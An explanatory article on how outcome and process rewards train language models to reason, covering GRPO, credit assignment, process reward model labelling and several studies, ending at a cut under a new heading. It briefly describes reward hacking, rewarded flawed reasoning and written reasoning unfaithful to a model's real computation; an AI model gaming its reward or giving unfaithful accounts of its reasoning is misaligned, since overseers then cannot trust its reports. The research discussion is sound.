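# How outcome and process rewards go wrong in training language models to reason

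## How reasoning is rewarded, and three ways it goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first used it widely to make answers more helpful and less harmful. Since 2024, when OpenAI released its model o1, they have also used it to train reasoning. The model writes out intermediate work on a problem in mathematics, programming or science, then gives an answer, and the reward depends on the written work, the answer, or both.

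Developers can reward the final answer or the reasoning that leads to it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of one openly documented reasoning model, finds both approaches in the literature. It also notes that nobody outside the companies knew how o1, Claude 3.7 or Gemini 2.5 had been trained, which is why much of the public evidence on these rewards comes from open models and academic experiments.

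Either kind of reward can go wrong in three ways. It can credit the wrong step, concentrate its errors on certain kinds of solution, or score bad reasoning as high as good reasoning or higher. People often confuse these failures, and telling them apart requires a little formal setup.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the question and everything written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software randomly draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, repeating this until the solution ends. The rule that turns the text so far into probabilities is called the policy, which is the language model itself. A rollout is one complete solution drawn from the policy. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce different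 rollouts.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) puts this in the standard notation. The state sₜ is the question x together with all tokens before position t, and the action aₜ is the token at position t. The next state is always the current state with the action appended, so the only randomness is in which token the policy chooses.

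A step is a self-contained piece of a written solution, usually a sentence or a line of calculation, and is larger than a token. The policy generates tokens, and people or scoring programs then divide the finished text into steps. They can divide the same text in different places.

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens from successful rollouts become more probable in the contexts where they occurred. The advantage, which is how much better an action or rollout did than expected, sets the direction and size of each adjustment. A positive advantage raises a token's probability and a negative one lowers it, and the larger its magnitude, the larger the change. The advantage is a single number, so it doesn't show why a rollout succeeded. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, an adjustment made on one problem also affects how it handles similar problems.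 The model generalises what it learns in this way, including bad habits.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward is a single score for a whole rollout, and it depends only on the final answer. In the survey's notation, for a rollout y of H tokens:

r(sₜ, aₜ) = 0 for every t < H, and r(s_H, a_H) = R(x, y).

Everything before the last token earns nothing directly. A process reward arrives at the end of each step instead. If step k ends at token τₖ, then:

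r(sₜ, aₜ) = Rₖ when t = τₖ, and 0 everywhere else,

where Rₖ depends on the question and on the text up to that point. The total for the rollout is the sum of its step rewards.

Outcome and process rewards usually come from different kinds of scorer. A short program can often check a final answer, and training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, describes a typical recipe. For mathematics, the model puts its answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a program awards 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. For programming contest problems, a compiler and a set of test cases check the code. A format reward, weighted equally with the reward for correctness, encourages the model to keep its reasoning between designated tags.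 The method is limited to problems with checkable answers, and DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

Few programs can check arbitrary reasoning in ordinary language, so step scores mostly come from a process reward model (PRM), a second model trained to produce them. A PRM can make kinds of errors that a string comparison can't.

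Either way, training needs an expected reward to compare the actual reward with. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets it from an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, which predicts the eventual reward from a partial solution. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that this prediction is hard for long reasoning because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on.

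*DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It drops the extra network. For each question the policy produces a group of n rollouts, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. If rollout i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards spread. Under outcome rewards, every token in rollout i receives the same Aᵢ. The *DeepSeekMath* team sampled 64 rollouts per question, and the *DeepSeek-R1* team 16. Two brakes keep each update modest: a cap on how much the objective can gain when a token's probability moves away from its old value, and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

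*VeriGate* (2026) points out that when every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The formula would also divide by zero in that case, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

GRPO also has a version for process rewards. *DeepSeekMath* standardises each step's score against all the step scores in the group, then gives each token the sum of the standardised scores from its own step onward.

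### Four rollouts about pens

Take a question small enough to follow by hand. Pens cost 2 dollars for 3; what do 12 cost? Twelve pens make four packs of three, and four packs at 2 dollars each cost 8 dollars. Suppose the policy produces these four rollouts:

| Rollout | Opening step | Closing step | Outcome reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 / 3 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 12 / 3 = 4 | 12 − 4 = 8 | 1 | +1 |
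| C | 12 / 3 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 6 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 × 2 = 72 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 1/2 and the standard deviation is also 1/2, so the advantages come out at exactly plus and minus one.

The reasoning in rollout A is sound. C has the right plan but makes a multiplication error. D multiplies where it should divide, then does correct arithmetic on a meaningless quantity.

B gets the right answer, 8, by an invalid method: it subtracts the number of packs from the number of pens. At 2 dollars for 3 pens, this method gives the right total for any number of pens that fills whole packs, because subtracting one pen per pack leaves two thirds of the pens, and each pen costs two thirds of a dollar. If the price were 5 dollars for 3 pens, B's method would still give 8, but the right answer would be 20. A tester who varied only the number of pens would never catch the error. A rollout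 like B, with a right final answer and at least one invalid step, is called a flawed positive.

Now score the steps instead. Let a careful grader give 1 to a valid step and 0 to an invalid one, and count D's closing step as invalid because it builds on a wrong quantity. Four of the eight steps earn 1, so the standardised scores are again plus and minus one. Summing from each step onward gives these advantages:

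| Rollout | Opening step | Closing step |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 |
| B | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −1 |
| D | −2 | −1 |

B has dropped from A's level to C's. That is the attraction of process rewards, at least with a grader who makes no mistakes.

### What a reward could measure

Whether a reward worked on these rollouts depends on what it was meant to check. That could be whether the final answer is right, whether each step is valid, or whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

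The pen example shows that a correct answer doesn't guarantee valid reasoning, since B's answer is right but one of its steps is wrong. The third question is whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. This is harder, and we can't tell from the text of the four rollouts. The model might have recalled "8" from seeing this puzzle in training and written A's two lines without using them. B's confused subtraction might also be an accurate record of how the model got that answer. Pan and colleagues use the word faithfulness for the degree to which the written steps correspond to the computation that produced the answer. They distinguish it from correctness, because a chain of reasoning can be correct without being faithful, or faithful but wrong. They also distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the text is to a human reader.

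These distinctions matter for reward design because answer checkers and ordinary PRMs use only the text. The text is enough to check an answer, and often a step, but it is poor evidence about the model's underlying computation.

### Telling the three failures apart

A credit assignment error occurs when the credit a step receives differs from its real effect on the reward, which is the expected reward just after the step minus the expected reward just before it. In the pen group, two of the four rollouts reached 8, as did two of the three that opened with 12 / 3 = 4. Four samples are weak evidence, but by this estimate the opening step raised the chance of success from 1/2 to 2/3. GRPO with outcome rewards reinforces that step in A and B and penalizes it in C, applying each rollout's full advantage. These updates partly cancel, leaving the step with a net increase in probability. C's reward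 of 0 was correct, but it still caused GRPO to penalize a good step.

Reward misalignment occurs when the reward itself ranks solutions or steps differently from how the quality of their reasoning would rank them. An outcome reward gives B the same score as A and a higher score than C, though C chose the right operation and B did not. Measuring each step's effect on the reward exactly would not fix this, because B's subtraction does lead to the reward and would get as much credit as A's valid multiplication. The tie between A and B is a fault for a developer who wants the method to still work when the price changes, but not for one who only wants right answers to questions like this one.

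Distributional bias means that reward errors, or training weight, fall unevenly over kinds of question, solution or step for reasons other than quality. It can't be seen in any single rollout. For example, a fifth rollout might work from the unit price, multiplying two thirds of a dollar by 12, and a PRM whose training examples all counted packs might score that approach low every time it appears. If a scorer errs on one solution in twenty at random, the errors mostly add noise, but if the same number of errors all fall on one method, the model will gradually learn to stop using it.

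The weighting can be lopsided even when every reward is right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If rollout D had also reached 8, the mean reward would be 3/4, the standard deviation would be about 0.43, and C's advantage would be −1.73 instead of −1, even though C itself would be the same.

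One failure can fall under more than one of these headings. A PRM that approves invalid subtractions shows reward misalignment, and if it approves them mainly on short problems, it also shows distributional bias. The categories are still useful because each calls for a different fix. Credit assignment errors call for a better estimate of what each step contributed, misalignment calls for a different reward, and distributional bias calls for different weights or a scorer trained on a wider range of solutions.

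Pan and colleagues name three problems that become visible when one treats the various reward methods as versions of the same thing: credit assignment bias, length bias (a preference for longer text whatever its merit) and faithfulness bias (a preference for plausible explanations over faithful ones). They also argue, more boldly, that all three express a single tension between optimising a proxy reward (a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants) and achieving true reasoning quality.

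That seems right for misalignment, which is nearly the same idea. It fits credit assignment less well. Even if the reward for the pen rollouts captured exactly what the developer wants, a method that spreads one number over a whole rollout would still penalize some good steps and reward some bad ones. The survey acknowledges that its unified view yields no formal predictions and offers it as a diagnostic checklist. It also treats faithfulness as structurally different from the other biases, because designers can in principle refine a poor proxy, but no refinement lets a scorer that reads only text observe the computation behind it. The common root is therefore a useful reminder to ask what a reward stands in for, but it gives little help in predicting which repair will work.

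### From step labels back to final answers

Researchers have moved back and forth between outcome and process rewards. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues proposed training a verifier to judge final answers to school mathematics problems. Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 then turned to supervising individual steps, and *DeepSeekMath* in 2024 was still exploring PRMs alongside outcome scoring. *DeepSeek-R1* returned to outcome rewards in January 2025. Its first model, R1-Zero, learned from rule-based rewards alone, and its accuracy on a 2024 American competition exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The paper gives three reasons for leaving PRMs out. First, a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a learned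 PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the policy finds ways to raise the score that do not serve what the score was meant to measure, and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. The team avoided learned outcome scorers on reasoning tasks because of hacking too, so that argument is not specific to scoring steps. "Inevitably" is also a strong word, because the discussion reports no measurements of the comparison. The paper acknowledges that its failed attempts do not show that PRMs cannot work, and that PRMs are good at reranking finished answers and guiding a search, but it concludes that in large-scale training the benefit did not justify the extra computation. Outcome-only GRPO has since become a common starting point for research, including work that tries to fix its weaknesses. *VeriGate*, for example, starts from the observation that GRPO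 has no explicit mechanism for assigning credit to steps.

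## Credit when only the final answer is rewarded

To judge what GRPO gets wrong by giving every token of a solution the same advantage, we need an exact measure of a step's real effect on the reward. Reinforcement learning has a standard one. The value V(s) of a state s is the reward to expect when the policy carries on writing from s. The action value Q(s, a) is the reward to expect when the policy takes action a in that state and then carries on. The credit of the action is the difference:

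A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

This is the advantage again, computed for one step instead of a whole rollout. A step in a written solution only adds text, so Q(s, a) is the value just after the step and V(s) is the value just before it. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each value is the probability of reaching a right answer from that point.

### Credit in the pen rollouts

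If we treat the frequencies in the four rollouts about pens as the policy's true probabilities, we can calculate a value for every step. As before, the question alone has a value of 1/2, and the opening 12 / 3 = 4 has a value of 2/3. The opening 12 × 3 = 36 has a value of 0 because the only rollout that starts with it fails. The value of a finished solution equals its reward.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Credit | Advantage under GRPO |
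|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 3 = 4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | +1/6 | +1 in A, +1 in B, −1 in C |
| 12 × 3 = 36 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1 in D |
| 4 × 2 = 8 | 2/3 | 1 | +1/3 | +1 in A |
| 12 − 4 = 8 | 2/3 | 1 | +1/3 | +1 in B |
| 4 × 2 = 6 | 2/3 | 0 | −2/3 | −1 in C |
| 36 × 2 = 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 in D |

GRPO gives even D's closing line the full penalty, although D had no chance left by then.

The credits in each rollout add up to its reward minus 1/2, the policy's expected reward at the start. The total is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 for A and 1/6 − 2/3 = −1/2 for C. GRPO's advantages are twice these totals because it divides by a standard deviation of 1/2. So, apart from the doubling, GRPO gives every step the whole rollout's total credit.

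B's invalid subtraction earns +1/3, the same as A's valid multiplication, so A and B stay tied under exact credit. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this. If the exact credits under any policy μ are used as step rewards, the expected total for another policy π is π's expected reward minus μ's. Since μ's expected reward is a constant, the policy that maximizes the credits also maximizes the original reward. (Raw action values do not have this property, and the same paper shows that they can lead to a worse policy.) Perfect credit assignment may therefore speed up learning, but the goal is still to maximize the outcome reward.

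### Whether uniform credit is an error

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call GRPO's uniform credit "a fundamental credit assignment failure". They argue that because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage even though tokens contribute unequally, training shifts the probabilities of some tokens in the wrong direction.

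GRPO gives every step in a solution the same advantage, but there is good evidence that steps contribute unequally. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated the chance of success before and after each step in solutions to competition mathematics problems, and found that most steps barely changed it.

The conclusion holds for a single rollout but not for the average over many rollouts, which the method relies on. GRPO is a version of REINFORCE, a policy gradient method from 1992. For each token, REINFORCE finds the direction to move the model's parameters to make that token more probable. It multiplies this direction by the rollout's eventual reward minus a baseline, then adds up the results. The expected value of this sum is the true gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which small parameter changes raise that reward fastest.

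The pen rollouts show how the errors cancel. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1/2 and −1/2. The opening 12 / 3 = 4 receives +1/2, +1/2 and −1/2, which average to its exact credit of +1/6. The opening 12 × 3 = 36 receives −1/2, which is also its exact credit.

The steps that follow 12 / 3 = 4 look less tidy. They receive +1/2, +1/2 and −1/2, while their credits are +1/3, +1/3 and −2/3, so GRPO's figure is 1/6 too high for each of them. But an equal excess on every alternative has no effect on average. The probabilities of everything the policy might write next add up to 1, so training cannot raise them all together. Mishra and colleagues give the proof themselves. For any baseline b(s) that depends only on the text so far, the expected contribution to the update is

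b(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0,

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a after text s, and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Padding is harmless on average for a similar reason. If the choice between two phrasings does not affect success, both phrasings meet the same mixture of good and bad outcomes, and neither gains on the other.

The same proof weakens another of their claims. They argue that in tasks with several turns and a reward at each, GRPO's advantage has a bias that grows with every turn, because GRPO subtracts the value of the starting state instead of the current one. In the pen example, this bias is the excess of 1/6 (2/3 minus 1/2). The bias makes the advantage a poor estimate of a step's credit, but it drops out of the expected update because it depends only on what came before the step.

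In practice, GRPO departs from this ideal in a few ways. The group average includes the rollout being scored, which shrinks the expected update to (n − 1)/n of its proper size, or three quarters for a group of four, but doesn't change its direction. GRPO also divides by solution length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. These terms change the weight of whole solutions and questions, which is a separate problem from credit within a solution. Giving every token in a solution the same credit does, by itself, make the updates noisier, but using more rollouts reduces the noise.

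### When the noise matters

The number of extra rollouts needed depends on how much of a token's advantage comes from other tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits each token's update into a part due to that token and a part due to the other tokens, and points out that in a long solution the second part can vary far more than the first. In the pen example, the opening 12 / 3 = 4 has a credit of 1/6, and the step after it adds +1/3 in A, +1/3 in B and −2/3 in C. These additions sum to zero, but their standard deviation is about 0.47, nearly three times the opening's own credit. The policy would have to write this opening 8 times to bring the typical error of the average down to 1/6, and 32 times to halve that error.

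According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods by Zhang (2026), solutions range from about 500 tokens for school problems to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Zhang still judges that whole-rollout credit works reasonably well for a single written solution, even a long one, because few of its decisions are critical. He expects serious trouble in agent tasks, where a model takes many turns with tools or websites. He estimates from a scaling argument, not a measurement, that the signal-to-noise ratio per action over 100 turns is about a hundredth of the single-turn figure.

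Credit is harder to assign in failed solutions. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to locate the first mistake in incorrect rollouts on difficult problems. More than 60% of these mistakes came after the 50th step. A uniform penalty on such a rollout also penalizes the dozens of sound steps before the mistake, and those penalties cancel only if the policy succeeds in other rollouts that begin similarly.

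The policy never succeeds on the hardest problems. Yang and colleagues found that at the start of training on a set of Olympiad-level questions, over 80% of groups had no correct rollout, so every advantage in those groups was zero. More sampling would solve this only in principle. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success about 1.6% of the time.

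Pan and colleagues say the root cause of credit assignment problems is that outcome rewards are sparse, arriving only at the last token. That is consistent with the noise and the empty groups, but sparse rewards do not make the expected update wrong. A developer with short solutions, moderately hard questions and plenty of rollouts may lose little by giving every token in a solution the same credit.

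### Measuring credit with fresh rollouts

The direct way to reduce the noise is to measure each step's credit. PPO, the older training method, uses a value network to estimate this credit, but Kazemnejad and colleagues found that such networks barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps in mathematical reasoning. Their method, VinePPO, drops the network and relies on the fact that a program can return to any point in a solution by feeding the partial text back into the model.

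At each boundary between steps, the policy samples K continuations, and the share that reach the right answer is the estimated value. A step's credit is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step receives that credit. The continuations are used only to estimate values, not as training examples. The update is correct on average for any K, but noisy when K is small. With three continuations after 12 / 3 = 4, all three would succeed in 8 cases out of 27. The estimate would then be 1 instead of 2/3, and A's correct multiplication would get no credit.

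The 2024 experiments used two models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B. The team first fine-tuned each model separately on two standard datasets, MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems). Every method trained on 64 rollouts per question, and VinePPO generated its continuations in addition to these. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other baselines, and it matched their best results in up to 3.0 times less wall-clock time. It also had higher test accuracy at any given level of training accuracy. For a while, these results were the best evidence that finer credit assignment is worth the extra computation.

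A later and much larger set of experiments supports the opposite conclusion. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six small models in 1,668 runs, with most of their comparisons specified in writing beforehand. In the main experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harder MATH problems. They cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut, and added the measured credit of each segment to GRPO's usual advantage.

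Updates that used the measured credit were 1.56 times as efficient as plain GRPO's, by the team's measure of how much a single update can improve the model given its noise. After equal numbers of updates, the model trained with measured credit was 1.5 percentage points more accurate. But continuations took up 91% of all the tokens generated. With the same number of tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates, while the version with measured credit made 50 and finished 14.3 points behind.

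Token counts overstate the time needed to generate continuations, since software can produce them efficiently in large batches. At equal training time, the gap was 7.8 points. Using one continuation per cut instead of four narrowed it to 2.2 points. A VinePPO-style variant, tested with longer solutions, came within 1.1 points of plain GRPO at equal training time but did not surpass it.

In a separate experiment that did not count the compute needed to measure credit, Singh and colleagues gave the measured credit a much larger weight. Accuracy ended 12.4 points below plain GRPO, even though the credit stayed closely aligned with an independent estimate of the true gradient. The model's outputs became more random and moved far from its original outputs, which the team interprets as a sign of over-optimization.

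These results don't refute VinePPO's, because Singh and colleagues did not reproduce its setup. Kazemnejad and colleagues used models of up to 7 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on the task, and nine continuations per step. Singh and colleagues also used solutions of at most 768 tokens, and uniform credit should do the least harm in short solutions. The gap at equal tokens shrank to 6.6 points when they allowed 768 tokens instead of 380. Whether it would close at 20,000 tokens is an open question, because longer solutions make uniform credit noisier but also make continuations take more computation. For small models and short solutions, though, the evidence favors using the computation for more plain updates.

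### What a rerun can establish

Zhang's survey describes the conditions under which sampling new continuations measures a step's causal effect. The experimenter must restore the exact situation before the step, then run the actual step in one branch and an alternative in the other. Both branches must continue under the same policy, length limit, answer checker and sources of randomness. Over many repetitions, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect relative to that alternative.

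A step's credit depends on the alternative it is compared with, so a claim about credit is incomplete without that alternative. If the alternatives are sampled at random from the policy, the result is the credit defined above, Q minus V. By that measure, C's slip 4 × 2 = 6 has a credit of −2/3. Compared with the correct line 4 × 2 = 8, the slip has an effect of −1. B's subtraction has an effect of 0 when compared with the correct line, because either line leads to 8.

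Feeding the text back into a model also does not fully restore the situation, because it does not recreate the stored intermediate results and random-number state of the original run. Zhang cites work from 2026 showing that this can add noise to credit estimates, and he recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much their results differ. For an agent, the text may also leave out the contents of a database or a web page that has since changed.

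Without reruns, a researcher has only logs of what the model wrote and whether it succeeded. Zhang gives a small example where a researcher cannot tell from such logs even whether an action helps or hurts. Suppose a condition that the logs do not record is on half the time. An agent takes action 1 when it is on and action 0 when it is off, and every attempt succeeds. In one world, action 1 always works, and action 0 works only when the condition is off. Choosing action 1 then raises the success rate by 1/2 on average. In another world, action 0 always works, and action 1 works only when the condition is on, so choosing action 1 lowers the success rate by 1/2 on average. Both worlds produce the same logs, so no amount of further logging would help the researcher tell them apart.

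The example depends on a hidden factor that affects both the choice of action and the result. A language model solving a mathematics problem on its own mostly avoids this difficulty, because it samples each token from probabilities that depend only on the visible text. Comparing logged solutions is therefore legitimate for the pen rollouts, but the estimates are weak because there are only four rollouts. For agents that act in a partly hidden environment, Zhang's result means that a credit score computed from text alone is a prediction, and someone has to check it against real reruns before treating it as an effect.

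### Whether step-by-step data would teach more

Another way to deal with noisy credit is to collect rewards for individual steps from people or programs, which is expensive. Jia and colleagues ask how much data this saves in principle. They compare a dataset of recorded solutions in which every step has its own reward with one in which each solution has only the sum of its step rewards.

Their method for the second dataset is to fit a step reward function whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then to train as if the fitted step rewards were real. The main theorem bounds the resulting error. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the same quantity under the fitted rewards. With N recorded solutions of H steps each, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

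|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / N ).

R is a set of |R| candidate reward functions, and the theorem assumes that it includes the true one. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π reaches the pair to how often the policy that produced the data did. If that policy opened with 12 × 3 = 36 a quarter of the time and π does so half the time, the ratio for that opening is 2. If π uses an opening that never occurs in the data, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

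This coefficient suffices, which is surprising. Researchers had expected learning from total rewards to require coverage of entire solutions, which can be exponentially harder to achieve than coverage of single steps. Since learning from step rewards also requires step coverage, Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in H. They suggest that any gap between the two in experiments probably comes from the algorithms.

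The result is weaker for language models than it sounds. It is strongest in problems where many different histories lead to the same state, as different routes lead to the same square on a board. When the state is all the text so far, each state has exactly one history, and the last state contains the whole solution. Step coverage then essentially reduces to coverage of whole solutions, as Jia and colleagues concede when discussing a method of training on preferences. Coverage of whole solutions can worsen quickly as solutions get longer. If π makes each token of some solution 1% more probable than the recorded policy did, the ratio for a solution of 1,000 tokens is about 21,000.

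The polynomial factor is not small either. To keep the bound constant, the number of recorded solutions has to grow with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data. Because this is an upper bound, real problems may need less. The theorem also applies only to a fixed dataset and a procedure that fits step rewards, which GRPO never does, so it doesn't show how well GRPO assigns credit.

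The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. This assumption fails if the step rewards measure validity and the outcome comes from an answer checker. A grader who gives 1 to each valid step would give totals of 2 for A, 1 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D, while the answer checker gives 1, 1, 0 and 0. Because the checker scores A and B the same, no method can recover the difference between them from its scores. The theorem compares coarse and fine reports of the same reward, so it does not show that checking final answers teaches a model as much about valid reasoning as checking steps would.

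### Correcting the first mistake

When every rollout fails, better statistics and VinePPO's continuations help little, because the estimated value is zero at nearly every point. Something has to supply a better step, and in Yang and colleagues' intervention training (InT), the model itself proposes it.

The model receives a problem, its own failed solution and a correct reference solution. It checks its solution line by line, identifies the first mistake and writes a single replacement step. The team discards replacements that give away the final answer. The idea is that comparing a solution with a correct one is much easier than writing a correct one, so a model can often find its mistake even on problems it can't solve.

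To test the replacements, the team took 334 competition problems that the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had failed in all of 128 attempts. Then the model continued from different starting points:

| The model continues from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| the sound steps plus the original mistake | 0.0713% | 29 of 334 |
| the sound steps only | 0.0726% | 31 of 334 |
| the sound steps plus a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 of 334 |
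| the sound steps plus a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 of 334 |

The first two rows show a limit of credit as defined in this section. Removing the mistake hardly improved the success rate, because the model almost always went wrong again. The mistake's credit was therefore close to zero, and even a perfect estimate of it would have done little to train the model to avoid the mistake. Replacing the mistake multiplied the odds of success by about 22, but much of that gain came from the reference solution. InT adds information that the outcome reward doesn't contain, and it works only when a correct solution is available.

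For training, the team kept replacements that led to at least one right answer in 32 continuations, which left 1,076 of roughly 4,500 problems. They fine-tuned the model to reproduce the sound steps and the replacement, but not the rest of the solution. When they included the rest, the model solved 111 of the 235 problems in a test set instead of 202, perhaps because this narrowed what the model tried. After fine-tuning, they ran 400 steps of ordinary GRPO.

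On 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a benchmark at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, accuracy rose from 11.68% for the original model to 25.62% with InT and GRPO. This gain of nearly 14 points is the paper's headline result, but GRPO alone reached 23.46%, so InT added about 2 points. The paper's average score, 33.72 with InT against 28.26 for GRPO alone, includes the training problems, where InT's lead was largest. On the four test benchmarks, the averages are 34.9 and 32.0, and InT led on each by between 1 and 5.5 points. The team did not compare InT with step scores from a PRM, because no high-quality PRM existed for this family of models and training one would have taken a lot of data and computation.

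## What a step's score measures

Researchers use the term "process reward" for three different quantities: validity, value and progress. Anyone training a PRM must therefore first decide which one its scores should predict.

A step is valid if it is correct given the question and the steps before it. Validity depends only on the text, so it stays the same whichever model finishes the solution.

Value is the action value from the previous section. Let sₖ be the question with all the steps before step k, let aₖ be step k itself, and let μ be the policy that writes the rest. In notation close to that of Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, the value is:

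Q_μ(sₖ, aₖ) = the probability of a right final answer when μ continues from sₖ and aₖ.

Progress is the change in that probability:

A_μ(sₖ, aₖ) = Q_μ(sₖ, aₖ) − Q_μ(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁).

For the first step, the subtracted term is μ's chance of success given only the question. If μ is the policy in training, progress equals the exact credit from the previous section. But μ can be any policy, and one policy may be able to reach the correct answer from a step where another can't.

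### Where the three disagree

The three quantities differ on several possible lines of a solution to the pen question (3 pens cost 2 dollars; what do 12 cost?). As before, the policy succeeds half the time from the question and two thirds of the time after 12 / 3 = 4. Suppose also that it detects the error 12 / 3 = 3 half the time, and that it succeeds only once in 20 attempts after working out the price of one pen, because it handles fractions badly.

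| Line | Valid? | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 − 4 = 8, after 12 / 3 = 4 | no | 1 | +1/3 |
| "3 pens cost 2 dollars", as an opening | yes | 1/2 | 0 |
| 12 / 3 = 3, as an opening | no | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| "No, 12 / 3 = 4", after that slip | yes | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| "One pen costs 2/3 of a dollar", as an opening | yes | 1/20 | −9/20 |

The first line is B's subtraction, which gets the same exact credit as A's valid multiplication. A stronger μ would also finish with 8, so the two steps would still get equal credit.

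The restatement is true but useless. A validity score gives it full marks every time the policy repeats it. A value score gives it 1/2, even though the policy already had that chance of success before writing anything. Only a progress score gives it zero, because the restatement leaves that chance unchanged.

The progress scores for the slip and its correction add up to +1/6, the same as the policy would have received for writing 12 / 3 = 4 straight away. Under validity, the slip still counts as an error even though the policy corrects it. That suits a grader who checks every line, but it is harsh if the grader cares about the solution's final argument.

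The unit price step is sound, but it scores low on both value and progress because the policy μ can't multiply fractions. The same step would have a high value under a policy that could.

Validity is hard to judge for steps that follow an error. The careful grader of the four rollouts rejected D's closing line, 36 × 2 = 72, but another grader could reasonably accept it because the arithmetic is correct. In many datasets and tests, this question doesn't arise because grading stops at the first error.

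### Labels from people and from completions

A PRM learns from labelled steps, and what it learns to measure depends largely on how those steps were labelled. For the dataset PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people follow detailed instructions to judge steps in solutions to MATH problems. Setlur and colleagues describe the resulting PRM as scoring correct steps above both incorrect and irrelevant ones, so these labels measure validity and, to some extent, relevance. Lightman and colleagues then tested the PRM by best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions, keeping the one the scorer rates highest, and counting how often its answer is right. Later papers, including *R-PRM* (2025), cite their work as evidence that PRMs beat scorers trained only on final answers.

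Math-Shepherd (2024) replaced costly human labels with Monte Carlo labels, which need only an answer key. As in VinePPO, a model samples several completions from the end of each step, and the label is the share that reach the correct answer. This share estimates the step's value, but many users of such labels treat it as a judgement of the step's validity.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used this method on a large scale for Alibaba's Qwen models. They took about 500,000 questions with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight completions from every step. A step's soft label is the share of its completions that reach the known answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. They discarded every step after the first one labeled 0.

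The lines about pens show how a hard label can go wrong. After the slip 12 / 3 = 3, each completion succeeds with probability 1/3, so at least one of eight succeeds about 96% of the time and the slip usually gets the label "correct". After the sound unit-price line, all eight completions fail about 66% of the time, and the line then gets the label "incorrect". B's subtraction always passes. *SCAN*, a 2025 method for cleaning Monte Carlo labels, starts from the finding that these labels both overestimate and underestimate the correctness of steps.

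The Qwen team's PRMs performed steadily worse as the team raised the cut-off, the share of successful completions a step needed to count as correct. A high cut-off would reject more wrong steps, but it would also reject sound steps in any problem that the completing model often fails to solve.

### How the labels compared

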